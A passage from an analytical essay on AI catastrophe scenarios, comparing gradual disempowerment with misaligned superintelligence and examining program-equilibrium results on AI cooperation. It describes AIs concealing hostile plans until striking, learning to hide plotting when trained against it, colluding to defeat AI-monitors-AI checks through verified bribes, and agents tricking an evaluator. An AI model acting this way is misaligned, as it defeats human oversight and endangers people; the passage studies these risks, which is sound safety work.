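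A third participant compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. One spends half on a human employee and half on five AI workers, and the other employs ten AI workers. The participant argued that investors would choose the second company and the first would go bankrupt. Greenblatt agreed that most people might lose their jobs quickly, but he distinguished losing a job from losing ownership, since the second company still has human shareholders. He estimated that feeding everyone on Earth currently costs about 1% of the world's output, and that this share would fall as the economy grew. The other participant answered that living as comfortably as people do today takes far more than food. Greenblatt conceded that the typical person should not find his argument reassuring.

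Greenblatt thinks a few people could keep control and feed the rest. That would guard against the loss of all human control but do little to protect democracy. One commenter in the forum discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* put the chance of gradual disempowerment or an extreme concentration of power at about 40%. The same commenter put the chance of a direct takeover by scheming AI at about 10%, after allowing for safety measures. The 40% figure includes futures in which Greenblatt would say humans had kept control.

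### Corrigible systems

Another commenter thought that *corrigibility* would solve gradual disempowerment directly. The term usually means a system's disposition to let people correct, redirect or shut it down, but the commenter meant something stronger, an AI that works as an extension of its user. Such an AI would be like prosthetic legs rather than servants who carry you in a sedan chair. A person with prosthetic legs still chooses where to go, so more powerful AI would make the user more powerful. The commenter admitted that this was a research direction, still far from a technical plan.

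Greenblatt agreed, but he pointed out that the paper did not, and one of its authors confirmed this. The author claimed that even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative, the representatives might not solve problems that require people to act together. For example, if small states in an arms race sent superintelligent diplomats to negotiate, the cleverest diplomats might race to be the first to commit to threats they could not withdraw. States with weaker diplomats might reject any complicated agreement because they feared it would eventually leave them without power. The author was not certain, and thought the answer depended on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter.

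If the two competing firms had corrigible AIs, Firm A could always order its AI to restore human review, and the AI would obey. But Firm B could still take A's customers if A restored review.

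## Why high pessimists expect misaligned superintelligence to come first

High pessimists doubt that anyone will have an honest superintelligent adviser to warn them. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022), Soares considered a proposal to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. He compared this with building an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Truthfulness is harder to define than diamond, which is just carbon atoms in a particular lattice, because it depends on what the listeners believe, what an honest speaker may leave out, and when translating an alien idea into human terms becomes manipulation. Soares thought researchers had basically no idea how to make a very capable AI keep pursuing even diamond, and he expected a truthful one to be much harder to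 build.

If he is right, aligned systems might well prevent Critch's Production Web, as Christiano and Shulman argued, but nobody will have any that are powerful enough to matter, so multipolar failure among aligned systems would never happen. A separate view is that it might happen, but researchers should spend most of their effort on something else. High pessimists tend to hold both views, which need different arguments.

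### Coming first and mattering most

Suppose humanity will survive only if it builds superintelligence without losing control of it and then stops competition among aligned systems from pushing people aside. Someone who puts the chance of success at 5% for the first step and 50% for the second gives humanity a 2.5% chance of survival. Alignment research that raised the 5% to 6% would add half a percentage point to that chance. Research on competition would have to raise the 50% to 60% to add as much.

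Critch's 2024 estimates lead to the opposite conclusion. They imply a 65% chance that people keep control of the early AGI systems and, if they do, only about a 23% chance of surviving the slower process. Raising the 65% by one point adds about 0.23 points to humanity's overall chance of survival, while raising the 23% by one point adds 0.65. Critch and the high pessimists can therefore agree about which danger comes first and still disagree about what to work on. The calculation leaves out difficulty, and a percentage point may be much easier to gain on one problem than on the other.

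### The sharp left turn

The forecast that humanity will never get as far as multipolar failure has three premises:

1. The abilities of AI systems will generalise further than their alignment, so no very powerful system will be individually aligned.
2. One misaligned superintelligence is enough to kill everyone.
3. It will do so before institutions have slowly drifted away from human needs.

Soares uses the term *sharp left turn* for the point where a system becomes capable in many fields it never trained on, but whatever kept it aligned until then does not carry over as well and may break.

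His main comparison is with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and it gave them brains that turned out to be good for much more than survival on the savannah. People then developed technology very quickly, mostly through culture and textbooks, with little change to their genes. Their abilities carried over to the new world they had made, but the "goal" of passing on genes did not, and they invented birth control. Bensinger and colleagues give the example of a taste for sugar and fat, which once led people to a good diet and now leads them to junk food.

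Something similar might happen to an AI that a company trains to run a chemistry laboratory. Each round of training makes it a better chemist and, the company hopes, a more obedient one. Later it learns mostly by reading, experimenting and improving its own methods. If it has a false belief about chemistry, some experiment will fail and it will correct the belief. But a goal that differs slightly from the company's won't make any experiment fail, so the AI will keep getting better at chemistry without correcting its goal.

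Soares wrote his essay partly as dialogues with imaginary versions of other researchers, and warned that he was probably misrepresenting them. The imaginary Vivek Hebbar objects that every correction in training teaches an AI a little about what people want as well as how to achieve it, so enough training with a good measure of success should produce a system that is both capable and aligned. Soares answers that this assumes all the system's abilities come from training. Another imaginary opponent, loosely based on Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, objects that engineers, unlike natural selection, can deliberately look for bad goals and train against them. Soares grants that a clever idea might work, but says he can already see why the ones he knows of would fail.

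The comparison with evolution shows that abilities can extend beyond the goal they were selected for. It supports near certainty much less strongly, because it is a single case and natural selection had no foresight. Culture also passes on values along with knowledge, so a system that learns outside its training might pick up human values there too. Bensinger and colleagues accept that machine learning is much less random than natural selection, but argue that both settle on the first simple solution that works well enough.

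One critic of the pessimists' case thought it relied on a sharp divide between weak systems, which can neither kill everyone nor help much with alignment, and strong systems, which can do both. The critic suggested that moderately strong systems might be able to help while people can still control them. Soares's later essay *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* offers a reply. He expects AI systems to be useful for making AI more capable long before they are useful for aligning it. He sees the same problem in research into how a system works, because researchers will probably find ways to make the system more powerful before they learn how to redirect it. On this view, moderately strong systems exist but mainly shorten the time left to solve alignment.

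Soares also doubts that tests on weaker systems can establish whether a more powerful one would be safe. He imagines a country that is considering making Bob its dictator and first lets him play dictator of a small town. Bob knows that the townspeople can still throw him out, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Similarly, a system that cannot take over the world is in a different position from one that can. This warning is reasonable, but it also means that years of good behaviour by weaker systems would do little to change Soares's mind. In 2022 he said he did not expect to get much more advance evidence than he already had.

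If the premise about alignment holds, the AIs in the stories about competition would not be obedient. Bensinger and colleagues distinguish choosing the right goal for an AI from getting any chosen goal into it. They regard the second problem as more fundamental and think developers are far from being able to control an AI well enough to cause a catastrophe by choosing its goal carelessly. The adviser that tells a firm to drop human review and the police system that reduces reported crime both reliably pursue the goals they were given, but MIRI thinks a superintelligent version of either would pursue something else.

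### Whether one system would be enough

Bensinger and colleagues ask readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people do, which amounts to about 200 years of thinking every week. Bensinger and colleagues accept that physical experiments would slow the scientists down, just as a car 100 times faster does not make a shopping trip 100 times shorter. But they expect a superintelligence to need fewer experiments, as space probe designers do, and to use tiny machines or engineered microbes that work much faster than factories.

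They also explain why such a system would have reason to get rid of people. People use land, energy and air that it could use for something else, and they might build a second superintelligence with different goals. Even if it did not see people as a threat, its self-copying machines could produce enough heat and waste to make the Earth uninhabitable within months. Critch's factories also use up what people need to live, but they belong to many competing organisations, while in MIRI's account one system with the wrong goal is enough to cause this outcome.

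A superintelligence that can outthink people might still face other superintelligences. If several companies are only a few months apart, the first misaligned system may not be far enough ahead to defeat the other companies' systems. Bensinger and colleagues compare the conflict to a modern army fighting a medieval one, but this analogy fits a fight between AI and people better than a fight between two AIs. High pessimists also expect superintelligences to cooperate with each other rather than protect people.

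The forecast can still hold without this premise. If no powerful system is aligned and several of them restrain one another, people may survive longer, but the systems still won't serve their owners. That world would be multipolar and might end in catastrophe, but it would lack the faithful advisers in the scenario that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

### Sudden death after an ordinary year

A Production Web is unlikely if the economy develops as Yudkowsky expects. In September 2021, responding to Christiano's prediction that AI would transform the world economy before anyone built superintelligence, Yudkowsky said he mainly expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until everybody suddenly died.

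Yudkowsky's reason was that people and their institutions hold technology back. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and the rest of the delay was bureaucratic, so an AI that could design one in an hour would change little. An AI might be able to drive but would still need permission to put a car on the road. Only an AI powerful enough to get around the bureaucracy could transform the economy quickly, and he expected such an AI to kill everyone. A reviewer of Critch's stories had pointed to similar obstacles to suggest that automation might take longer than Critch assumed, while Yudkowsky saw them as a reason to think that superintelligence will arrive first.

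He also rejected the idea that an AI slightly weaker than a world-changing one must have nearly as much effect. Chimpanzees have nearly all of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than a tenth of the effect on the world. This shows that a small difference in design can matter enormously, but not that AI companies will cross such a threshold before their products have replaced most workers, because companies, as Christiano had pointed out, differ from evolution in choosing designs for their usefulness. Yudkowsky answered that wanting a smooth increase in usefulness does not guarantee one.

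The investor and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn suggested that same month that doom might come in slow motion, arguing that an AI would want to maximise its chance of winning rather than its speed. Yudkowsky agreed about the aim but expected the AI to hide every hostile act while it raised its chance of success from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9999%. Distant galaxies drift permanently out of reach every minute, so the AI would strike once the loss from waiting longer outweighed the gain. In his example, tiny machines that have already spread around the world kill everyone within the same second, and people might not notice during their last week that they are already doomed.

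Yudkowsky thought an AI might realise that it would benefit from taking over before it realised that it should hide this, and gave better than even odds that its plotting would be visible for a while. He expected its developers to find some excuse to continue. If they trained against the plotting and it appeared to stop, they would probably congratulate themselves, although the AI might only have learned to conceal it. He was much less confident about the order of events than about the ending, and suspected that chaotic things might happen earlier than he could foresee.

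Yudkowsky's account describes a hidden plot, so it explains only some kinds of slow decline. If an AI conceals everything, people see a normal economy and normal politics. In the accounts of Kulveit and Duvenaud, by contrast, people can see jobs disappearing, tax revenue from wages falling, and protests no longer working. A hidden AI could cut that process short, but need not be its cause. Yudkowsky's account also fits a long calm period as well as a short one, so calm is weak evidence for or against it.

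The order also depends on whether one dates the loss of human control or human extinction. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, quotes a researcher known as Davidad, who expects extinction to be 10 to 20 years away because robotics is difficult, but thinks people could permanently lose control within one to five years through economic competition or psychological dependence on AI. Mowshowitz finds these dates plausible and does not rule out that people have already passed the point of no return. A slow process could therefore become unstoppable before anyone builds a misaligned superintelligence, even if the superintelligence is what later kills people.

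Once AI is past the sharp left turn, the forecast depends mostly on the premise about alignment, because if that premise is true, there are no aligned superintelligences to compete with each other. But gradual disempowerment only requires AI that is good and cheap enough to replace most workers, officials and soldiers, and companies might achieve that with systems they can still control. The forecast therefore also depends on how long the world stays between that level and superintelligence. Few institutions would have time to decay in six months, but over thirty years Critch's process could be well advanced before the first superintelligence exists.

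A participant in the discussion of Critch's stories similarly concluded that failures involving many systems would become the main risk in a slow enough takeoff. This participant thought a slower takeoff would give people more chances to prevent both kinds of failure, but would reduce the danger from a single system much more.

### What Soares said to an imaginary Critch

In Soares's 2022 essay, an imaginary Andrew Critch proposes that the AI companies agree to take the danger seriously, stop racing and not cut corners on safety. Soares replies that the chance for this disappeared in late 2015 and that his impression of relations between the companies is still "nope". He adds that even if they did agree, they would have to use the time gained to end the danger before somebody outside the alliance built a deadly AI, and their leaders would have to be able to tell good plans from bad ones.

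Soares supports attempts to form such an alliance because it would relieve much of the time pressure. He thinks it would be undignified for the world to die because of antitrust law, which Critch thought might stop boards from agreeing to slow down. But he doesn't expect an alliance to provide enough time, because he thinks so few researchers are working on the central technical problem.

The imaginary Critch then asks for global coordination, or for a major government to regulate AI everywhere. Soares says this can't be done, though he would like people to prove him wrong. He suggests they practise on pandemic preparedness, since Covid-19 had just given the world a warning. He also thinks regulation would not relieve enough pressure, because officials can't recognise a real solution and building an unaligned AGI gets cheaper every year. He still calls sufficiently good global coordination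 "a win condition", but he thinks the world is nowhere near achieving it and will still need technical solutions.

None of this addresses Critch's stories about what competition could do even when each company mostly gets what it asks for, because the dialogue is about using politics to prevent misaligned AI. The real Critch also wanted something more technical than the imaginary one. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he had asked for technical research on how AI systems interact, as well as political agreements.

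Soares does not dismiss Critch's problem. He says that a solution to the sharp left turn is "necessary but not sufficient" and that he supports work on other real problems. He complains that alignment researchers have many contingency plans and almost no Plan A. He thinks the central problem is only normally hard, and that a hundred fairly independent attempts by two hundred people might convince him the odds were good. This argument about how to divide researchers' time could justify asking most of them to work on alignment even if multipolar failure were a serious danger later.

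### Too hard to align or too hard to stop

In September 2021 an anonymous participant in an online chat asked Yudkowsky whether his outlook was so grim mainly for technical or social reasons, and he said technical. He thought that even if a few careful projects or major governments worked together, somebody else would build AGI and kill everyone three months to two years later, and that the governments could not prevent this unless they were willing to start nuclear wars. The participant replied that this sounded like a failure of humanity to coordinate. Yudkowsky answered that he had not been considering a humanity with a "collective telepathic hivemind", and that at any level of coordination he found remotely plausible, the problem was technical.

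The same events can be described as a technical failure or a coordination failure. If alignment were easy, it would matter less that so many groups can build AGI, and researchers could take as long as they needed to solve it if every group could agree to wait. Yudkowsky called the problem technical because he thought there was even less hope of such an agreement than of solving alignment.

His own account of how the world ends involves a lot of competition. He expected DeepMind to build AGI first and another company to follow within about a year. If that company was Anthropic, it might also hold back. But within two years the technology would reach Facebook's AI laboratory, hobbyists and intelligence agencies that had stolen the code, and sooner or later somebody would give the system too much computing power. If ten such groups decided independently and each had a 90% chance of showing restraint,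 the chance that all ten would do so is only about 35%. It hardly matters which group fails, so this scenario closely resembles one of Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes.

Yudkowsky also described the time left before AGI as a shared resource that AI researchers were using up. Researchers gain status and higher salaries by publishing, and each publication helps others build AGI sooner. He wanted DeepMind and other laboratories to let people keep dangerous discoveries secret and still earn promotions. This proposal was meant to change researchers' incentives, much as a penalty would change the incentives of the two firms that dropped human review.

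In a preface to the chat, Yudkowsky relayed Critch's warning that such pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because people who think coordination is impossible won't try it. Yudkowsky said that at least some of the leading people at places like DeepMind and Anthropic would probably rather coordinate than destroy the world. He was mostly pessimistic about what would happen after the technology spread further. He still thought it better for the world to end a year later than immediately, and urged anyone who wanted to coordinate to contact whoever was in the lead.

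### A worldwide halt

By 2025, MIRI was asking for the agreement that Yudkowsky had found implausible. Bensinger and colleagues want governments to ban the development of superintelligence everywhere until researchers know how to align it, which they think could take several generations. A ban in the United States and a few allied countries would not be enough. As a first step, they want governments to build an "off switch" for advanced AI. Governments would identify the companies involved, track the hardware, confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites and decide in advance who gives the order to stop. The same arrangements could help with smaller emergencies, such as AI programs flooding the internet with traffic.

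In *AI as a science*, Soares explained why he preferred a full stop to a pause for more alignment research. He imagined officials trying to decide which companies could safely continue. One company would report that its AI rarely said bad words, another that its AI could not yet deceive people, and a third that it had set its AIs to watch each other. Without a good theory of how these systems work, officials could not tell which claims mattered, and everyone who wanted to continue would have money and influence. He recommended looking instead for another way to a good future, such as copying human minds into computers, though he thought that was dangerous too.

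A worldwide ban is a structural remedy. Bensinger and colleagues point out that if a cautious project stops voluntarily, its incautious rivals will carry on. They also warn that shutting AI down will get steadily more expensive as it becomes more important to the economy, which is part of the reason Critch's companies became impossible to stop. Like Duvenaud, they reject the idea that comparative advantage will protect humans, noting that people did not keep trading with horses after they had cars.

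Competition can also explain why someone would deploy a misaligned system. Suppose a company believes that it has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it builds superintelligence and that its less careful rival has a 30% chance. If the company is sure the rival will go ahead, building first seems to lower the risk from 30% to 20%. The rival may reason the same way, believing that it is the more careful one. Both then race, although neither would cause a catastrophe if both stopped. If they agreed with MIRI that the risk was close to 100% whoever built it, neither would gain anything by going first. By trying to convince people of this, MIRI is also trying to change the incentive to race.

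High pessimists can reply that even without competition, a single world laboratory would still have to get the right goal into a superintelligence. According to Soares, it would probably have only one real chance. Rob Bensinger, lead author of *The Problem*, writes in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment* that the argument for doom rests mostly on alignment and deployment being difficult or strange and new, and not on strong claims about society. The accounts of gradual disempowerment do rest on strong claims about society.

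But the near certainty still depends on a prediction about what governments will do. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90% if governments do not respond aggressively soon. Someone could accept every technical premise and still be fairly hopeful if they expected governments to impose the ban. Predicting that governments will fail requires a reason, which will probably include competition between companies and countries.

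### Others who worry about both

One commenter on Critch's 2021 post thought its stories were well written and showed that some important problems don't come from any particular agent's aims. But the commenter thought the biggest problems do, and called the post "a distraction from them". The commenter cited Christiano and Kosoy as having a similar opinion. Neither had argued that extinction was nearly certain, so someone can think multipolar failure deserves less attention without being as pessimistic as MIRI.

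Someone can rank multipolar failure second and still be somewhat optimistic about alignment. A participant in a forum exchange on the page *All of Raymond D's Comments + Replies* expected the matter to be settled quickly in one of two ways. Human-level AI might seek power and sabotage the research meant to align it, leading to an ordinary takeover. Or it might do that research honestly, and AI systems would soon serve their principals almost perfectly. The participant saw little reason to spend time or money on gradual disempowerment in either case. An AI that perfectly serves a few owners may still do nothing for everyone else, and the participant did not claim that most people would survive or keep any power.

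Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts that misaligned AI could kill everyone first but still treats gradual disempowerment as a major problem. He divides the future into two phases. In Phase 1, people must solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse, or they lose. In Phase 2, they must keep control of the future while AI becomes better than them at essentially everything. He thinks gradual disempowerment is the default outcome of Phase 2, doubts that humans would survive it for long, and knows of no good solution. He also thinks Kulveit and colleagues understated their case.

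He expects some owners to give up control deliberately to stay competitive, as the boards in Critch's story did, and some people to set their AI systems free. In his account, none of this requires the systems to disobey, misunderstand their instructions or conspire with each other. But once an AI has no owner, it has no principal to be aligned with, so this part of his account is no longer about individually aligned systems.

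In a summary that Mowshowitz discusses, the "gradual" process takes only five to ten years, and he thinks the point of no return could come sooner. Many forecasts of superintelligence fall close to that range, so it is hard to predict which danger would come first.

He also thinks it would be much harder to stop people from using AI than to stop companies from developing more powerful AI. A limit on use would have to restrain every company, government and individual who could gain by replacing a person, whereas a ban on development would have to restrain only a limited number of laboratories. If MIRI's halt stopped development just short of superintelligence and lasted several generations, companies could spend decades replacing people with the systems they already had. Gradual disempowerment could then become the more urgent danger, unless governments stopped development early enough that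 AI still needed people for much of the work.

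## Why high pessimists expect superintelligent systems to cooperate with each other

Yudkowsky expects that if several companies build superintelligence within months of each other, the systems will make a deal rather than keep each other in check as people might hope. He explains why in points 34 and 35 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons he expects AI to kill everyone. In point 34, he imagines 20 superintelligences that all want different things, with humanity alongside them, and he thinks the natural outcome is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". The systems could examine each other's code and work out which promises the others would keep. People can't reason reliably about such code, so they couldn't join the deal.

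Point 35 applies this to plans for using one AI to police another. Suppose a company asks one AI to design tiny machines and a second AI to check the designs for danger. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker with paperclips. The designer can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its design, without knowing what the checker wants. If the checker can verify the commitment, it has a strong reason to approve the design. For readers who doubt that an AI could bind itself like this, Yudkowsky gives a simpler version in which the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in its design, and a superhuman checker can see that the new system would divide the universe between them.

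### Misaligned and aligned systems

If the systems are misaligned, having many of them does not make people safer. A company that adds a tenth AI to watch the other nine only adds another member to the coalition. The world would still be multipolar in the sense that many systems existed, but people would in effect face a single opponent.

If the systems are aligned, the same ability would help people. The advisers of the two firms that dropped human review could each verify that the other would keep human review, and both firms would earn 10 instead of 6 without an inspector or a penalty. Each owner could rely on an aligned adviser to read the code. *AGI Ruin* doesn't draw this conclusion, but it follows from the same claim, and it gives high pessimists another reason to rank multipolar failure second. Competition that every owner wanted to end would probably not last long among systems this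 good at making agreements. The agreements would serve the owners, though, and people with no superintelligence acting for them might get nothing.

### How two programs can come to trust each other

In the 1980s game theorists began to ask what would happen if players could read each other's strategies before choosing. Suppose each of the two firms submits a program, and each program reads the other before deciding about human review. Firm A's program keeps review if the other program is identical to itself, and otherwise drops it. If B submits the same program, both firms earn 10. If B submits one that drops review, A's program drops it too, and B earns only 6. Neither firm can gain by changing its program, which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named a *program equilibrium* in 2004. But the arrangement is fragile, since one extra space in B's program would make A's drop review.

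In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues studied a more flexible program called FairBot. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it, as long as its system of logic proves only true statements. Vladimir Slepnev had shown in an unpublished draft that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This result isn't obvious, because each needs a proof about the other before it will cooperate.

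The proof uses Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", the theorem guarantees that the system can also prove the statement itself. The condition is harder to meet than it looks, because such a system cannot prove in general that everything it proves is true. If both firms submit FairBots, the argument goes like this:

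1. A's program keeps review if it can prove that B's program will keep it, and B's program does the same for A's. Anyone can see this from the code.
2. A proof that both programs keep review would include a proof about each of them.
3. So if there is a proof that both keep review, both really do keep it.
4. Step 3 is the condition in Löb's theorem, so a proof that both keep review exists.
5. Both programs find the proof and keep review.

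Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, explain Step 4 with a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate." Suppose the programs had a proof of that sentence. They could check the proof, which would verify the sentence, and then use the sentence to prove that both will cooperate. They would then cooperate. This reasoning shows that verifying the sentence would lead to cooperation, which is all the sentence claims. The reasoning therefore proves the sentence, and the programs cooperate.

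Real programs can't search forever, but Critch and his co-authors showed that the result still holds if each program checks only proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough. They asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and around 95% guessed that the search would fail and the programs would not cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since checked this kind of cooperation by computer in the proof language Lean. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the FairBot theorem a proof of concept. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) found that leading language models already reason well about programs of this kind.

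People could be left out of the cooperation the theorem describes. The program that Critch and colleagues studied cooperates only with an opponent whose cooperation it can verify. It won't cooperate with a well-intentioned opponent whose code is too tangled to analyse, and people have no source code to show it. Barasz and colleagues also designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but exploits any program that cooperates unconditionally. Soares, in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, likewise rejects the idea that a paperclip-making AI would leave humanity a few stars for game-theoretic reasons.

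### Merging instead of trading

AIs might not have to trust each other for long if they can merge into one system. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared them with two corporations that want to cooperate. The corporations can trade, but they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these costs but makes it harder to keep managers working in the owners' interest. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive for two AIs, which could build a third to pursue a combination of their goals. A participant in a later discussion described how they could do this without proving anything. They would agree on a design, build the new AI where both could watch, gradually hand over their resources and then shut down.

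Dai returned to the idea in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), in response to the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had compared people in a world of far more capable robots to retirees in a foreign country. Retirees have few skills to offer, but the laws that keep the peace among residents also protect the retirees' savings. Dai answered that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people could not count on such laws to protect them.

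In a discussion of *AGI Ruin*, somebody suggested that a slow takeoff might help because AIs would develop under human laws and have years of practice in cooperating with people. A defender of Yudkowsky's view replied that the AIs could spend eight years in a human economy and then simply agree on new rules for the time after people were gone.

Dai also saw a problem for corrigible systems, which let people shut them down or change them. Such a system probably couldn't merge with one that nobody can shut down, or with one that answers to a different owner. If merging is a large advantage, owners who insist on keeping control will fall behind owners who don't. In the case of the two firms, firm B would not want a joint adviser that firm A could switch off, so merging the advisers would come close to merging the firms. The advisers could still make agreements as separate systems, but without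 what may be the most efficient way to coordinate.

### Code that nobody can read

FairBot is a few lines long, but a modern AI model consists of billions of numbers that nobody fully understands. Paulson (2023), in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, compares AIs that read each other's code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans. He also doubts that AIs will have explicit *utility functions*, which score how good each outcome is, so there may be no clear goals to combine. A dishonest AI might also show its partner false code, or copy itself elsewhere and break its promise there.

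Ruthenis (2023), in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, expects superintelligences to solve the alignment problem for themselves. They could then state their own values precisely and agree to build a joint successor whose values each of them could check. Humans could not join this agreement because they would not know how to state their own values precisely or check the successor's.

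Ruthenis thinks an alliance could form even without any of this, and imagines a tribe whose land two rival industrial nations want to colonise. A clever member of the tribe offers each nation a secret deal against the other. But the nations' diplomats meet each other far more often than they meet the tribe. They see through the scheme, make each other better offers and divide the land. The story makes it plausible that people would bargain badly against AIs that communicate much faster than they do. It is weaker evidence that the AIs would stay united, since colonial powers also fought each other, sometimes with local allies.

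Programs can cooperate somewhat even when they can't fully read each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues had programs play the prisoner's dilemma with only a belief about which program they were facing, and more accurate information led to more cooperation. Unreadable code may therefore reduce cooperation without preventing it. Developers who want one AI to check another could make collusion harder by limiting what the two know about each other. The experiments used simple programs in a simple game, so they can't establish how well superintelligent systems could cooperate with partial information.

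### When the trusting program does worse

Critch has helped to develop this theory, and his own results show that transparency does not guarantee cooperation. He and his co-authors compared two programs. One, like FairBot, defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. The other cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of the second program defect against each other, although most people would expect them to cooperate more readily than two copies of the first. The argument from Löb's theorem now works in reverse, so each copy finds a proof that the other will defect, and defects. With programs like this, both firms would drop review and earn 6.

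Critch and his co-authors suggest that the same could happen to human institutions that cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other well. Even simple cases are hard to predict. Critch's team could only conjecture what would happen when the suspicious program met the trusting one, and Duclaux and colleagues settled the question four years later.

Yudkowsky could reply that a superintelligence would know these theorems and choose a program that works. That is plausible for a system that can redesign itself, but less so for one that still reasons in whatever way its training produced.

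The same work also gives people some hope of joining a bargain. Two institutions could inspect each other's policies and staff, then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. If each has a firm policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will, the prediction is self-fulfilling and they need no contract. But each side has to understand the other well enough to believe the statement, and according to point 34, people could not understand a superintelligence that well.

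### Who gets how much

Both firms prefer keeping review to dropping it, so they only need a way to trust each other. Bargaining is harder when several deals would be better than a conflict and each side prefers a different one. DiGiovanni (2023) argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that programs like FairBot solve the problem of trust but don't settle who gets how much.

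A deal can fail because one side has a secret. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a standard model in which war destroys resources, so both sides would gain from a peaceful split if they agreed on who was likely to win. Suppose two AIs, A and B, could fight over resources worth 100, and would lose 10 each by fighting. If both know that A has a 60% chance of winning, A expects 50 from a war and B expects 30. Both prefer peace if A gets between 50 and 70. But if A has a secret weapon and puts its own chance at 85%, it expects 75 from a war and refuses anything less. B still insists on at least 30, so no split satisfies both. A could reveal the weapon, but B might then find a defence against it.

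Goldstein applies the model to conflict between AI and people, where these failures seem especially likely to Goldstein because people find AI abilities hard to measure. If AIs can judge each other's strength better than people can, they would make peace with each other more easily than with people, as Yudkowsky predicts. But Goldstein also points out that rapid growth in AI abilities makes promises less credible, because the side that gains strength may later demand a better deal. That could also upset agreements between AIs, unless they have already merged.

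AIs might also commit themselves too early. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race toward each other, and one who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. If both do it at once, they crash. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) warns that AIs could face the same pressure to commit before they have thought carefully, and that by changing their own code they could bind themselves more firmly than people can. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they have slightly different ideas of which demands are fair. When they meet many years later, they end up in an all-out war.

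Yudkowsky thinks sensible agents would make such tactics unprofitable. Suppose two AIs have to divide $10 and get nothing if they disagree. When one demands $6, the other can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The greedy AI then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so it would have done better to ask for half.

DiGiovanni objects that this works only if the greedy AI chooses its demand in response to the other's policy. It may have committed itself earlier so that the other's policy could not influence it. Honest disagreement can also prevent agreement. If each AI sincerely believes that $6 is its own fair share and $4 is the other's, each will accept a demand for $6 with a probability slightly below 4/6, so they will fail to agree at least a third of the time. Yudkowsky has said that he doesn't know how to resolve the underlying problem. DiGiovanni and Kokotajlo still expect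 very capable AIs to avoid disastrous conflict in most cases.

Failed bargains between misaligned superintelligences would do little to protect people, since a war between such systems could also kill everyone. The risk of failed bargains does more to weaken the hope that aligned systems would quickly end destructive competition, because two loyal systems could each demand too much for their owners and start a war that neither owner wanted.

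### Systems too weak to bargain this way

Yudkowsky says that human-level systems could not verify the commitment in his example of the designer and the checker. But gradual disempowerment could begin with AIs at about that level, since a system can replace accountants or soldiers without being able to prove anything about a rival's code. DiGiovanni warns that AIs may gain enough power for high-stakes bargaining before they are good at it.

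If this stage lasts only a few months, aligned superintelligences might arrive in time to repair the damage. If it lasts for decades, most people may already have lost their property and political influence, and the superintelligences would bargain on behalf of whoever still had some. In the meantime, governments with honest advisers could make ordinary agreements, but they would need inspectors and penalties to enforce them.

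The same limit gives developers some time to use AIs to check each other. But weaker systems may also be able to collude. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports of 2026 incidents in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator and some ended their own runs to get information for others. Copies of one model may cooperate just because they reason alike.

### A balance among many systems

Some writers think people would be safer with many superintelligences than with one. In a 2023 draft on how many superintelligences to expect, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned. Humanity then has a 10% chance of a good outcome if one system defeats all the others, but if a large population survives, about a tenth of its members will side with humanity. People might also have some influence as junior members of a coalition, as small states do in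 alliances.

This argument can hold even if the superintelligences unite. If each of Yudkowsky's 20 systems had an independent 10% chance of being aligned, there would be about an 88% chance that at least one was, and the average number would be two. Suppose two are aligned, and all 20 merge into a system that gives their goals equal weight. A tenth of its goals would then favour people, which might easily be enough to keep them alive. The argument fails if the other 18 can defeat the aligned pair with little effort instead of including them. It also fails if the companies all use the same flawed training methods, because all 20 systems could then be misaligned. High pessimists expect none of the systems to be aligned, so their disagreement with Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein is largely about alignment.

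Several systems also have to survive long enough to form a balance. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simplest model, the leading system defeats its rival if

time to prepare an attack < rival's delay + time to prepare a defence

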